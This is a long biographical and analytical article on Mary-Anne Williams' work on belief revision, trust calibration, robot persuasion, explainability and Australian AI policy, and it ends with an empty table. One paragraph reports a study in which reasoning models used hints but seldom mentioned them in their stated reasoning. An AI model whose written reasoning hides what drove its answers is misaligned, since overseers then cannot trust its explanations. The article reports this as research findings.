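# Mary-Anne Williams on responsible AI, innovation and AI governance

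## Career and central ideas

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian artificial intelligence researcher and, since 2026, the first Chief AI Scientist of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. She began in logic, studying how a machine should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. She later studied robots that interact with the public, the law and policy of AI, and how companies manage AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps and can take actions. Her later writing relies on two overlapping but distinct terms, "responsible AI" and "human-aligned AI".

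### Career

Williams studied biochemistry, mathematics and computer science before receiving a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Sydney in 1994, according to her current University of New South Wales (UNSW) profile. Her thesis, *Transmutations of Knowledge Systems*, was about belief revision, the branch of logic that deals with changes of mind. Her papers from the following years list the University of Newcastle, north of Sydney, as her address. She received a Master of Laws from the University of Edinburgh in 2008. According to a 2025 Stanford Law School biography, she has been associated with CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and computing, since 2009.

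By then Williams was running the Magic Lab at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Mary-Anne Williams*, she was the lab's founder and director for 18 years, and its partners included IBM, Google, Samsung, Softbank and the Commonwealth Bank. In 2019 her team won the social robotics world championship at RoboCup, an international robotics competition. In October 2020 UNSW (2020) announced her appointment to the Michael J Crouch Chair for Innovation, which had been vacant since 2016. The chair is in the business school, and much of her work since then has been about firms. She also founded the UNSW Business AI Lab, which has more than 80 academics.

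Commonwealth Bank announced Williams's appointment as its chief AI scientist on 18 May 2026. CommBank's *Commonwealth Bank appoints leading AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams* (2026) described the job as leading a team of senior AI scientists and shaping the bank's research agenda. Reuters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia names Mary-Anne Williams as chief AI scientist* (2026) reported the bank's statement that no Australian lender had previously had such a role. The bank already had a partnership with the Magic Lab and had topped up the scholarships of two of Williams's doctoral students. Since 2022 she has also sat on the advisory board of Kit, a company in the bank's group.

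Several online profiles are out of date. STEM Women's *Mary-Anne Williams* still places her at UTS. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) elected her a fellow in 2015, and its profile, *Professor Mary-Anne Williams*, still lists the Crouch chair. The most recent evidence for each role is below.

| Role | Began | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Director, Magic Lab, UTS | about 2002 | Ended in 2020 with the move to UNSW |
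| Michael J Crouch Chair for Innovation, UNSW | October 2020 | Current on 18 May 2026, according to CommBank; absent from the present UNSW profile |
| Deputy Director, UNSW AI Institute | 2022 | "Previously" held, in the present UNSW profile, though a list lower on the same page still shows it |
| Lead, UNSW Business AI Lab | 2022 | UNSW gives 2026 as the final year |
| Chief AI Scientist, Commonwealth Bank | 2026 | Current |

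Williams has probably given up the chair, but her UNSW profile omits it and gives no end date. The Next Web's *CBA names AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams as Chief AI Scientist* reported that her research base at UNSW would "continue in parallel". It called this the usual pattern for such moves and cited neither employer. The UNSW profile offers some support, as it still lists a doctoral student under her supervision and a $540,000 Australian Research Council grant, running from 2026 to 2029, on how organisations manage generative AI agents. Reuters and The Next Web found no published start date for the bank job, while Alvaro (2026), in *CBA appoints inaugural chief AI scientist*, gave June.

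### Belief revision

The problem in Williams's doctorate fits in a small example. Suppose a program holds three beliefs, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how firmly it holds them:

- Tweety is a bird (0.8)
- All birds fly (0.4)
- The corner shop shuts at five (0.3)

The program now learns that Tweety cannot fly. The first two beliefs together imply that Tweety can, so simply adding the new one would create a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could then "prove" any statement. It could restore consistency by dropping either "all birds fly" or "Tweety is a bird", and logic allows either choice. In *SATEN*, which describes a belief revision program that ran in a web browser, Williams and Sims use nearly the same example, except that their Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and remark that the question of what to remove "has no clear answer".

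The program uses the ranking to select which belief to give up. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, it gives up the generalisation, and the result is that Tweety is a bird that cannot fly. If the two numbers were swapped, it would keep the generalisation, and the result would be that Tweety is not a bird. Williams and Sims suggest ranking the laws of a system above contingent facts and default assumptions. "All birds fly" is a default, a rule that holds until an exception turns up, so a low number suits it.

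This approach goes back to Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. They set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Gärdenfors and Makinson then showed that a ranking by firmness, which they called epistemic entrenchment, is enough to determine how a system responds to each new piece of information. Computers could not use this result as it stood, and Williams (1995), in *Iterated Theory Base Change*, addressed two obstacles. The ranking had to cover every sentence in the language, and there may be infinitely many. AGM also gave no support for revising more than once, because it returned a new set of beliefs without a new ranking to guide the next revision.

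Williams's solution was to rank only a finite set of beliefs, from which the program can work out the ranks of the rest. Each new piece of information then changes the ranking itself, but as little as possible. In the example, "Tweety cannot fly" gets its own number, so the program can weigh it against whatever information it receives next. In *Determining Explanations using Transmutations*, Williams and Foo call this process of changing the ranking "transmutation", which explains the title of the thesis.

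The corner shop illustrates an objection to Williams's standard method, which keeps the largest top slice of the ranking that is consistent with the new information and discards everything beneath it. Here the slice has to stop above 0.4, so the method discards "All birds fly" and also the shop's closing time, which has nothing to do with birds. The philosopher Hans Rott showed in *Just Because* that a mechanism Williams had introduced suffers from this "drowning effect". He traced the fault to the method's grading of a derived belief by the weakest premise in the best argument for it. That grade does not reflect whether a low-ranked belief is independent of the conflict above it.

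Williams and Sims concede that the standard method keeps a belief only if the ranking contains an explicit reason to keep it. Their program therefore offers alternatives, including maxi-adjustment, which works down the ranking level by level and removes only the beliefs that take part in a conflict. It keeps beliefs outside the conflict, such as a shop's closing time. Maxi-adjustment is slow because the program has to examine every subset of the beliefs at each level, and in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of beliefs.

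None of these methods specifies who should set the ranking, or how. In SATEN, the user enters it. The theory covers only what a machine should do once somebody has decided what matters more. Williams has continued to work on belief revision (the publication list in UNSW's *Professor Mary-Anne Williams* includes a paper on it from 2024), and the question of who sets the priorities also arises in her writing on responsible AI, where the conflicts are between people's interests.

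### Responsible AI and human-aligned AI

In the 2023 essay *Australia’s unfair advantage in the new global wave of AI innovation*, which is mainly about national policy, Williams defines responsible AI in three sentences. The first calls it a commitment to design, develop, deploy and oversee AI systems by ethical principles that put first the "safety, rights, values, and interests of all stakeholders". People and organisations make commitments, so on this definition a model alone is not responsible AI, however well it tests. "All stakeholders" also includes people who never use the system, such as an applicant whose loan it assesses.

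Under this definition, responsible AI follows best-practice guidelines, standards, regulations and laws. It also considers immediate and long-term ecological, social and economic effects, so legal compliance is necessary but not sufficient. Systems should be reliable, secure, resilient and sustainable. Their owners must keep monitoring and adapting them to deal with bias, hostile attacks and changes in what society needs, so a system that qualifies as responsible at launch can later stop qualifying.

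The definition is a weak test because it is hard to disagree with any of it. It sets no thresholds and, more importantly, no order of priority. For example, a bank that tightens its fraud detector may stop more thefts but also freeze more innocent customers' accounts. This makes customers safer but harms their other interests, and the definition puts both first. By the reasoning in Williams's own early papers, such a conflict remains unresolved until someone ranks the two.

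Human-aligned AI has a narrower standard. In the UNSW profile, Williams describes the aim as aligning AI with "human preferences and expectations", mostly those of the people who use the system or work beside it. She argues, roughly, that people will not depend on AI for work where failure would be serious unless they trust it, and that to trust it they want guarantees that its results will match their preferences and expectations. Present AI agents run on unknown data and on statistical models so large that even their makers cannot fully explain what they do. Without explanations, nobody can show that a system is safe or fair, or satisfy a regulator that it obeys anti-discrimination law. Alignment in practice therefore requires explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand why a system gave a particular output.

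A fluent explanation can raise people's trust in a system that does not deserve it. Current chatbots will fluently explain almost anything, whether or not the explanation describes how they reached their answer. A better goal than raising trust is trust calibration, in which people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability warrants. Williams pursues that goal directly in her later robot studies.

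A system can also be human-aligned without being responsible. An assistant that quietly screens out rental applicants with foreign names may match a landlord's preferences exactly, but it violates the rights of everyone it turns away. The Stanford biography adds "values" to preferences and expectations, which helps a little, but those values could be the landlord's. Only the 2023 definition, which includes "all stakeholders", protects the applicants.

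### The altruistic robot

Even with a single user and no third parties, preferences are hard to determine because people seldom state them in full. *The altruistic robot: Do what I want, not just what I say* (Billingsley, Billingsley et al., 2017) addresses this problem. Williams is one of its seven authors, as is Gärdenfors, the G in AGM. They want to spare the robot's owner "exhaustive instruction and stipulated preference ordering". The robot has to work out the ordering from how the person behaves, whereas SATEN's user had to type it in.

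The paper assumes that the person has a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the person wants it, and that the robot cannot see this function. The robot therefore treats every instruction or reward, along with its timing and circumstances, as evidence about the function. It uses this evidence to rank outcomes and choose its actions, sometimes acting before anyone has asked. The two learning methods for this are contemporaneous entropy learning and context sensitive learning, and the paper reports experiments on both that support their usefulness in guiding a robot's actions.

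Suppose someone asks for coffee at eight every weekday, when they sit down to work, because they want to start work awake. A robot that only follows orders would wait to be asked each morning, but one that learns from timing and context could have the coffee ready on weekdays and leave the person alone on weekends.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) at Berkeley studied how far a robot should trust its own reading of what a person wants. They showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer and serve the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. But the robot performs worse if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest a middle course that errs on the side of obedience. The altruistic robot departs further from obedience,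 because when it acts before a request it has no order to check its guess against, and its first sign of a mistake may be a complaint. It therefore needs a good way to revise its beliefs about its owner. Milli and colleagues also looked at how a robot might detect that its model of a person is wrong.

### Experiment, argument and practice

Support for Williams's views comes from experiments, argument and practice in organisations, and strong support of one kind does not make up for a lack of another.

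The experiments include the tests of the altruistic robot and a longer series of studies in which people worked with robots or on-screen advisers. A well-run experiment can show that a change in the machine altered what those participants did in that task. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether a bank's customers would react to a chatbot in the same way.

Williams's work ranges from theorems to opinion essays. The theorems of belief revision are as secure as anything in the field. If a revision meets the AGM conditions, a ranking determines it. The theorems do not show that the conditions suit a particular machine, or that its ranking is a good one. The 2023 essay depends on premises about the world, including that Australia's diversity will help it build fairer AI. If such a premise is false, the essay can mislead even if every step of its reasoning is sound, and only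 data can settle whether the premise is true.

Williams's practical work covers interviews, advice to managers and now her post at CommBank. It can show what organisations have adopted and what people in them see as obstacles. CommBank's announcement is good evidence that the bank created the role and that Williams intends to work on the "societal implications of AI" there. To establish that customers have benefited, the bank would need to publish outcomes, such as error rates in its lending and fraud decisions before and after a change.

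## Experiments and public trials with robots

The Magic Lab tested its ideas on the public as well as on volunteers. According to CIO Australia's *Inside the 'Magic Lab' where robots learn how to manipulate our emotions*, Commonwealth Bank and the property company Stockland received Chip, a humanoid robot made by the Spanish firm PAL Robotics, and worked with UTS and other universities to study how people would interact with it in shops. Researchers also dressed up and moved as robots to see how the public reacted to greetings ranging from high-fives to hugs. UNSW's profile lists two more field studies led by Meg Tonkin, one of a robot in a shopping centre (2017) and one of a commercial robot at an airport (2018). Williams told CIO Australia that nobody could do this kind of work without a robot, because it takes "enormous experimentation".

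The group's research on trust also started with a robot, then moved online and later into simulation. Sarita Herse led the research and combined four of the studies in a doctoral thesis, *Optimising Outcomes of Human-Agent Collaboration using Trust Calibration* (2022). The studies use recommender systems, which are programs that suggest an option and let the person choose. Reliance is easy to observe in these systems because the person either takes the suggestion or doesn't.

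### Trust in second-best advice

In *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?*, Herse, Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2018) studied how two factors affect people's trust in a robot that recommends restaurants. These were embodiment, meaning whether the adviser has a physical body, and "preference elicitation", which combined involving the user in the process with explaining the recommendation. They measured trust by users' decisions and by how credible users found the source of the advice. In earlier experiments the adviser had recommended the best option available, but here it recommended one that was not the best, and the researchers added an element of risk to make the choice more realistic.

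Preference elicitation significantly increased trust. Embodiment had no detectable effect, but a single restaurant task is weak evidence that it never matters.

The first result complicates efforts to build trust through explanation, because people trusted the robot more when it involved them and explained itself, even though its advice was second-rate. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of explaining. Consultation alone may account for the whole increase in trust.

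### Trust before and during a task

Three years later Herse, Vitale, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Using trust to determine user decision making & task outcome*, asked whether the trust a person brings to a task predicts how well the task goes. To measure trust by behaviour, they adapted the Trust Game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. In that game, one player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples this amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. The player loses money if the stranger gives back less than the player sent, so the amount sent serves as a measure of trust.

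In the main study, which followed two pilot studies, this initial measure significantly predicted the outcome of the task. The type of assistance and the difficulty of the task also interacted. Participants did about as well on the hard task with correct assistance as on the easy task with no assistance.

The link between trust and outcome is a correlation, and people who are more trusting at the start may differ in other ways, such as how much attention they pay. Trust also helps only when the adviser is right, since trusting a bad adviser leads to more mistakes.

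Herse, Vitale and Williams then tried to change people's trust while they worked. In the online experiment reported in *Using Agent Features to Influence User Trust, Decision Making and Task Outcome* (2022), participants made an initial decision and could change it after seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent showed a disclaimer, asked the user for more information or had no extra feature, and the items varied in difficulty. Participants switched to the agent's answer more often on hard items, whichever feature they saw. The features influenced trust and decisions, but the direction and size of the effect depended on both the feature and the difficulty. A company therefore cannot assume that printing the same disclaimer under every answer always makes users more careful.

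### Telling good advice from bad

Herse's group interpreted these decisions with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. Suppose someone sorts medical scans into diseased and healthy. A hit is a diseased scan that the person calls diseased, and a false alarm is a healthy scan that the person calls diseased. The theory turns the two rates into two scores:

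- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- Bias: c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person is guessing. A negative c means that the person leans towards saying yes. Here are two readers with invented rates:

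| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 |
| B | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |

B finds more disease than A but is no better at recognising it. B just says "diseased" more readily.

The same arithmetic applies to advice. Following an adviser who is right counts as a hit, and following one who is wrong counts as a false alarm. Someone who moves from A's rates to B's accepts more good advice and more bad advice, so they trust the adviser more but are no better at judging the advice.

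Whether the extra trust helps depends on how often the adviser is right. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a person with B's rates gets about 91% of answers right, against 84% for a person with A's. If the adviser is right only half the time, B's rates give 81% and A's still give 84%. The two are equally accurate when the adviser is right 62.5% of the time. Calibrating trust means giving the extra trust only when the adviser is more reliable than that, which is hard for users who do not know how reliable their adviser is.

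### A program that estimates trust

Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Simulation evidence of trust calibration*, gave this job to the adviser. Their article appeared online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024. The program cannot see how much a person trusts it, so they used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. In outline, with invented numbers, such a program works like this:

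1. It starts with probabilities for the user's level of trust, say 50% high and 50% low.
2. It records what the user does and updates the probabilities. Suppose that users with high trust accept 90% of recommendations and users with low trust accept 40%. One acceptance raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 69% (0.45 divided by 0.65), and a second raises it to 84%. If the user had rejected the first recommendation, the probability would have dropped to 14%.
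3. It works out how each available feature would probably affect the user's next decision and later trust. The features are the same as in the online experiment: a disclaimer, a request for more information, or nothing extra.
4. It selects the feature with the best expected result over the rest of the task, then goes back to step 2.

A badly timed disclaimer can lower accuracy more than a well-timed one raises it. For example, if a disclaimer shifted a user from B's rates to A's, the user's accuracy would rise from 81% to 84% on items where the agent is right half the time, but fall from 91% to 84% on items where the agent is right 90% of the time.

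The simulation results were consistent with this. Herse and colleagues compared their POMDP model with a control that had no additional features and with a model that picked features at random. Task accuracy was highest with the POMDP, next highest with the control and lowest with the random model, so choosing features at random was worse than leaving them out. This is probably the most useful result in the series for responsible AI, because a firm can add a warning label at little cost to look careful.

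But the users were simulated, so their reactions to a disclaimer came from the researchers' model of people. A planner that relies on a similar model has an advantage it would lose with real customers, who might stop reading the disclaimer after the tenth time or work out that it appears whenever they agree too often.

Some evidence from real people supports the general approach. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could vary in reliability with the weather. Their system monitored when people relied on the drone and showed a cue to reconsider when that reliance looked inappropriate. The cues improved both trust and team performance, according to the review of earlier work in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025). Okamura and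 Yamada's system responds to problems after detecting them, whereas the POMDP plans ahead, so their result supports well-timed prompts in general but leaves Herse's particular model untested on people.

According to the 2025 paper, early systems displayed their confidence or reliability all the time, which can add to the user's workload, while newer ones choose when to display it or adapt their behaviour to the person. The Predictive Reliance Calibrator, for example, estimates how likely the person is to rely on the machine if shown the cue, then decides whether to show it. The central idea of the 2023 simulation is therefore still current, though its three features now look simple.

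Language models make users' trust harder to estimate. Herse's agents gave one kind of advice, but a chatbot may correct grammar, plan a holiday and describe a photograph in the same conversation, and be far more reliable at one of these tasks than at another. Someone who learns to trust it on grammar may then trust it to plan a holiday. To detect this, a program would need a separate estimate of trust for each kind of task, and would have fewer observations for each estimate.

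### Privacy

A program that calibrates trust has to record how a person responds to advice, and that record is personal information. A social robot in a shop can collect much more, since it may need to recognise faces and voices. Williams told CIO Australia that people will meet some robots only once, and asked, "Do you want them all to know who you are?" She wanted a balance between intrusion into people's lives and a useful service.

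In 2018, Jonathan Vitale led an experiment on privacy and user experience, *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You*. Its title suggests that being open about data is in designers' own interest. That may well be the argument most likely to persuade a company, but users can like a robot for explaining that it stores their faces without their privacy being any better protected. To judge whether such a design is responsible, a researcher would also need to know whether people understood what they agreed to, whether they could refuse and still get the service, and what happened to the data afterwards.

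*Privacy First* (2019), led by Tonkin, is about designing "responsible and inclusive" robot applications for studies in public places. The word "responsible" thus appears in Williams's published work four years before the definition in her 2023 essay. In public places, unlike in laboratories, a robot's camera also captures passers-by who never agreed to take part. They are stakeholders too under the 2023 definition, so the consent of the person talking to the robot is not enough.

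### Authority and persuasion

Agrawal and Williams studied human obedience to a robot security guard in 2017 and followed that work in 2018 with a field study, *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*.

Obedience is a problem for any method that infers trust from behaviour, because people can obey without trusting. A person who backs away when a robot guard becomes aggressive may trust its authority, be frightened, or only want to avoid a scene. If a program like the one in the 2023 simulation ran on such a robot, it could record a frightened person as trusting and its approach as successful. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking people afterwards why they complied, or by checking whether they still comply when refusing is easy.

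Failed persuasion can also do harm. *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?* (2021), by Alam, Johnston and colleagues, including Williams, examines how emotion and logic interact in "persuasive backfiring", in which attempts at persuasion push people away from the intended view. For example, a robot that urges someone to see a counsellor might make them more determined not to go. Good intentions are therefore a poor guide to whether a persuasive robot is safe, particularly with people who are already unwell.

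### The manipulation objection

Williams has been open about her interest in persuasion. She told CIO Australia that robots need emotional and social intelligence, partly so that they can get people to help with things they cannot do alone. Her example of a robot without it was a mail robot that rolls past someone in the corridor to deliver a letter to that person's office. She said a robot that can only solve problems behaves "like a classical psychopath", while a vacuum cleaner with social skills could turn picking up toys into a game so that children would clear the carpet for it. The headline and the reporter's summary use the word "manipulate", but Williams's quoted remarks use "persuasion", which she said requires a robot to communicate "what the problem is for which you need help".

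That remark suggests a reasonable test, which is whether a robot gives people a reason they can weigh and reject. A robot that states its problem and asks for help does this, while one that manipulates people bypasses their judgement. The vacuum cleaner is a doubtful case because the children may never learn what the game is for. People accept this from parents, who do it every day, but would object to a shop that used a game to sell children something.

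An obvious objection to this research is that any robot's owner can use a technique for raising trust. The restaurant study, for example, increased people's trust in a robot that was giving them less than the best advice, and Herse, Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues saw implications for "marketing and health promotion". Herse also led a shorter paper the same year, *Bon Appetit! Robot Persuasion for Food Recommendation*.

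The later work on calibration answers part of the objection. The goal in the 2023 simulation is an accurate result, so making people trust bad advice doesn't help the program meet it, and reducing their trust can help when the advice is likely to be wrong. This is an improvement on measuring success by trust alone.

This protection depends on the program's goal being accuracy. If a company made sales the goal instead, the same program, using the same mathematics, would estimate which customers were easily persuaded and could withhold the disclaimer from them. Many commercial decisions also have no agreed measure of accuracy. A scan has a correct diagnosis, but the best home loan for the customer may be a poor one for the bank, so someone has to decide whose result the program improves. Williams's early belief revision program left the same kind of choice to the person who entered the ranking.

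Outsiders could check which goal a system serves. An auditor could feed it recommendations known to be bad for the customer and count how often the disclaimer appears.

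## Essays on law and national AI policy

*Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (Surden and Williams, 2016) examines how the law might help a pedestrian who has only a second or two to guess what a self-driving car will do. In later essays, Williams applies a similar concern to whole organisations, and then to a country that buys most of its AI from abroad.

### Cars that people cannot read

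People already live among machines that move freely, such as cars, and machines that computers control, such as lifts. Both are fairly easy to predict, because a person steers the car and the lift can only go up and down. A self-driving car moves freely with a computer in control.

Pedestrians stay safe largely by working out what drivers intend, an ability psychologists call "theory of mind". Someone who sees a driver look up and slow down infers that the driver has noticed them and will wait, because that is what they would mean by doing the same. A car without a driver gives the pedestrian much less information. It may look the same whether it has detected them from 100 metres away or mistaken them for a signpost. Surden and Williams call this technological opacity. An opaque car can be safe and behave properly but still do things that the people around it did not expect.

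The article explores how law could make self-driving cars, robots and drones more predictable. One option is to require signals, such as a light showing that the car has detected someone ahead. Unless regulators set one signal for all manufacturers, pedestrians would have to learn a code for each brand. Even with a standard signal, a light meant for one person might lead another to step into the road. Another option is to restrict movement, for example by banning sudden manoeuvres that a computer can perform safely but that startle people, though this would lose some of the benefit of the computer's quick reactions.

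Neither kind of rule requires the car to explain its reasoning. The pedestrian only needs to know what the car will do next, and a light can show that even if the engineers cannot say how the software interpreted the scene.

### Explanation as proof

Williams later called for AI to be explainable as well as predictable. She launched an AI Policy Hub in 2018, and her chapter "Explainable artificial intelligence" appeared in a handbook on big data law in 2021. In her UNSW profile, she argues for human-aligned AI on the grounds that nobody can show a system to be safe, fair or lawful without explanations.

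Showing that a car is safe through testing alone, without any explanation, takes a very large number of miles. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough miles without a fatal crash to bring that chance under 5%, which is about 3/p miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

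That was out of reach for a test fleet in 2016, but injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison did not require anyone to explain the software's decisions. It also suggests that, at least for those cars in those cities, opacity did not cause the harm that Surden and Williams's argument might have led one to fear.

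The test mileage was too small to establish the death rate, and a result from dry American streets may not apply in snow or after a major software update. An explanation of why the car drives well would help engineers judge whether it will do so in other conditions.

To test a lender for fairness, an auditor can send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decisions differ. The auditor can also compare error rates between groups, which may reveal discrimination through a stand-in such as postcode. But neither test shows why the lender refused a particular applicant. Hima Lakkaraju, a computer scientist interviewed in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, describes guidelines that give people affected by an automated decision a right to know what caused it. She adds that human decision-makers need explanations to know when to override the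 tool.

The law may require a different kind of explanation from the one Williams seeks. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, published in 2024, argues that explanation in administrative law exists to justify a decision and need not explain the decision-maker. Human officials' motives are also hidden, and courts examine the reasons those officials give. On this view, a benefits agency could lawfully use an opaque model if it gave good legal reasons for each result. The weakness is that a system could produce acceptable reasons for decisions it reached on other grounds, and only tests across many cases would expose the pattern.

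Language models make this problem worse. Lakkaraju calls them "deceptively explainable". In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Someone relying on that reasoning would usually have missed what had influenced the answer.

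An alternative to asking a model how it reached an answer is to look inside it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a difficulty with methods that examine only a small part of a very large model. The part can be misleading about the whole, just as a small patch of ground can look flat even though it is on a mountain. This makes it hard to be certain which process the model followed, especially if someone is trying to hide it.

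Williams's claim is therefore too strong for average safety and fairness between groups, because tests can largely establish both. It is more convincing for individual decisions and unfamiliar conditions, but only if the explanations are faithful. Even a faithful explanation does not establish who must answer for a mistake, and the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* warned in 2019 that explainability alone could not settle questions of accountability.

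### The race to lead

Williams (2019) moved from individual AI systems to national policy in *The Artificial Intelligence race*, an essay that grew out of a November 2018 presentation to Australia's four national academies. She argued that AI would reshape the economy and national security, and that countries which only bought it would lose control of their data and much of the profit. In her view, Australia could not train more engineers than the United States or China, but it could lead by using its legal system, education and relatively inclusive society to manage the risks better.

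She sorted those risks into five groups:

- **Economic:** automation and its effects on jobs and productivity. Williams recalls that wages in Britain stagnated for 80 years during the industrial revolution.
- **Privacy:** surveillance and the sale of data without consent.
- **Safety:** mistakes by unreliable or badly designed systems, such as an image classifier that confuses a dog with a muffin.
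- **Security:** deliberate attacks, including cloned voices and the hacking of automated power grids.
- **Social:** bias, discrimination and threats to democracy.

She also named four challenges, in governance, corporate power, responsible AI and education, and proposed a strategy for each. She insisted that Australia must pursue all four strategies together because, for example, oversight contains market power, and companies will build responsible AI only if governments provide incentives and legal limits.

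Her evidence that Australia was behind is mostly persuasive. In 2018 Australia had fewer than 30 AI start-ups, compared with 245 in Britain and 1,394 in the United States. That year's federal budget allocated A$29.9 million to AI over four years, which she calculates as 30 cents per Australian per year. The same calculation gives about 68 Canadian cents for the Canadian plan she cites and about US$8.60 for South Korea's.

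Some of the other figures are unreliable. A chart in the essay lists AI funding of US$200 billion over five years for the American defence research agency DARPA, a hundred times what DARPA had announced. The essay also puts Australian research and development at 0.4% of GDP in 2015, but total spending was close to 2%, so the figure probably covers only government budgets. Neither error changes the conclusion that Australia was spending little on AI.

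The argument is weaker where it moves from managing risks to leading in AI. A country could become very good at regulating imported AI without producing any. Williams says that Australia must reduce the risks to lead, and also that being at the forefront is the best way to reduce them. Leading and reducing risks could reinforce each other once under way, but something has to start the process. She asks for new funding and "aggressive targets" but gives no amount or target.

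### The "unfair advantage"

The 2023 essay, one of 13 in a collection on responsible AI, keeps the same five risks, four challenges and four strategies. Its main addition is Williams's list of national strengths: the rule of law, democratic institutions, a stable economy, openness to technology, good education, cultural diversity, and leading positions in finance and health.

In business, an unfair advantage is a strength that rivals cannot easily copy. Most of these strengths don't qualify, because Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands also have stable democracies, good universities and reliable courts. Australia might still have an unusual combination of strengths, but the essay does not compare it with such countries, which would be necessary to show that.

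Williams also contradicts herself about universities in the essay. Early on, she blames a "lack of university and industry collaboration" for helping foreign companies take the Australian market. Later she counts "existing strong ties between academia and industry" among the advantages. She may mean that the ties are good but too few, since she adds that they need more investment to scale. In her 2019 essay she was harsher, ranking Australia among the worst of the OECD's mostly rich member countries at transferring knowledge out of universities.

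Williams argues that a multicultural country can make its algorithms fairer by training them on diverse data. But a diverse population does not automatically produce diverse training data. Someone has to collect the data with people's consent, and those who rarely deal with banks or hospitals will be missing from the records.

Even a representative sample can include too few people from a small group to show precisely how often a model is wrong about them. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population and a lender tests its model on 10,000 representative records, 300 of them from the group. If the model is wrong about 10% of the time, the lender can measure its error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points for everyone else, but only to within about 3.4 for the group. To measure both equally well, the lender would need far more records from the group than a representative sample provides.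 Australia's diversity gives developers people to ask, but they still have to collect the extra records and pay for them.

### Do Australians take readily to AI?

Williams cites the high use of smartphones, the internet and digital services as evidence that Australians are open to technology. She infers that they will take up AI quickly and that they understand its potential and ethical implications. This seems at odds with her complaint in the same essay that industry adoption has lagged for two decades, although consumers and companies may differ.

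*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, allows a more direct check. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries.

| | Australia | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 50% | 66% |
| Willing to trust AI | 36% | 46% |
| Have had training or education in AI | 24% | 39% |

Only 30% of Australians thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Australians' enthusiasm for earlier technology has evidently not carried over to AI. The averages include emerging economies, where people tend to be keener, so Australia would look less unusual beside other rich countries, but still not like a natural leader. Many Australians are certainly aware of the risks, but the training figures give little reason to think that they also understand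 the technology unusually well.

Low trust in AI can be reasonable. If the systems on sale are unreliable, wary customers judge them more accurately than eager ones do, and may push companies to produce evidence. That would support Williams's case for responsible AI, but it undermines her suggestion that Australia would be an attractive testing ground for new applications.

### Homegrown technology

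Williams's most contentious claim in 2023 is that adapting other countries' technology and focusing on "safe and responsible" AI "is not enough". She wants Australia to also develop its own expertise and systems. Otherwise, she argues, its spending on digital infrastructure prepares the market for foreign suppliers.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in the federal government, has made much the same point with figures. He says that about 71 cents of every dollar spent on digital advertising in Australia goes to Google or Meta, and that Uber has roughly 80% of the rideshare market. In his account, Australians were "exceptional adopters" and foreign shareholders got the value. Sue Keay, in *Australia at the AI crossroads*, likewise called in 2025 for national investment in AI infrastructure and datasets. Keay directs the UNSW AI Institute, where Williams was deputy director, so their views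 are not entirely independent.

Charlton's figures show where the profits went, but not that an Australian search engine would have succeeded or repaid the public money needed to build it. The same doubt applies to a national AI model, which would have to compete with much richer companies abroad and with models that anyone can download for free.

In 2019 Williams also asked whether Australia could safely import AI that others had built around different values. A buyer can test an imported model but usually cannot see its training data or control its updates, whereas a local developer could. Building AI locally would therefore give a country more control, but it would not by itself make the AI responsible, because the model would be just as hard to explain and its owners could have the same commercial motives.

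### Policy since the essays

In 2019 Williams complained that Australia had no AI strategy. In December 2025 the federal government published a National AI Plan, whose three goals are to capture the opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The table compares it with the four strategies.

| Challenge | Williams's strategy | Government approach |
|---|---|---|
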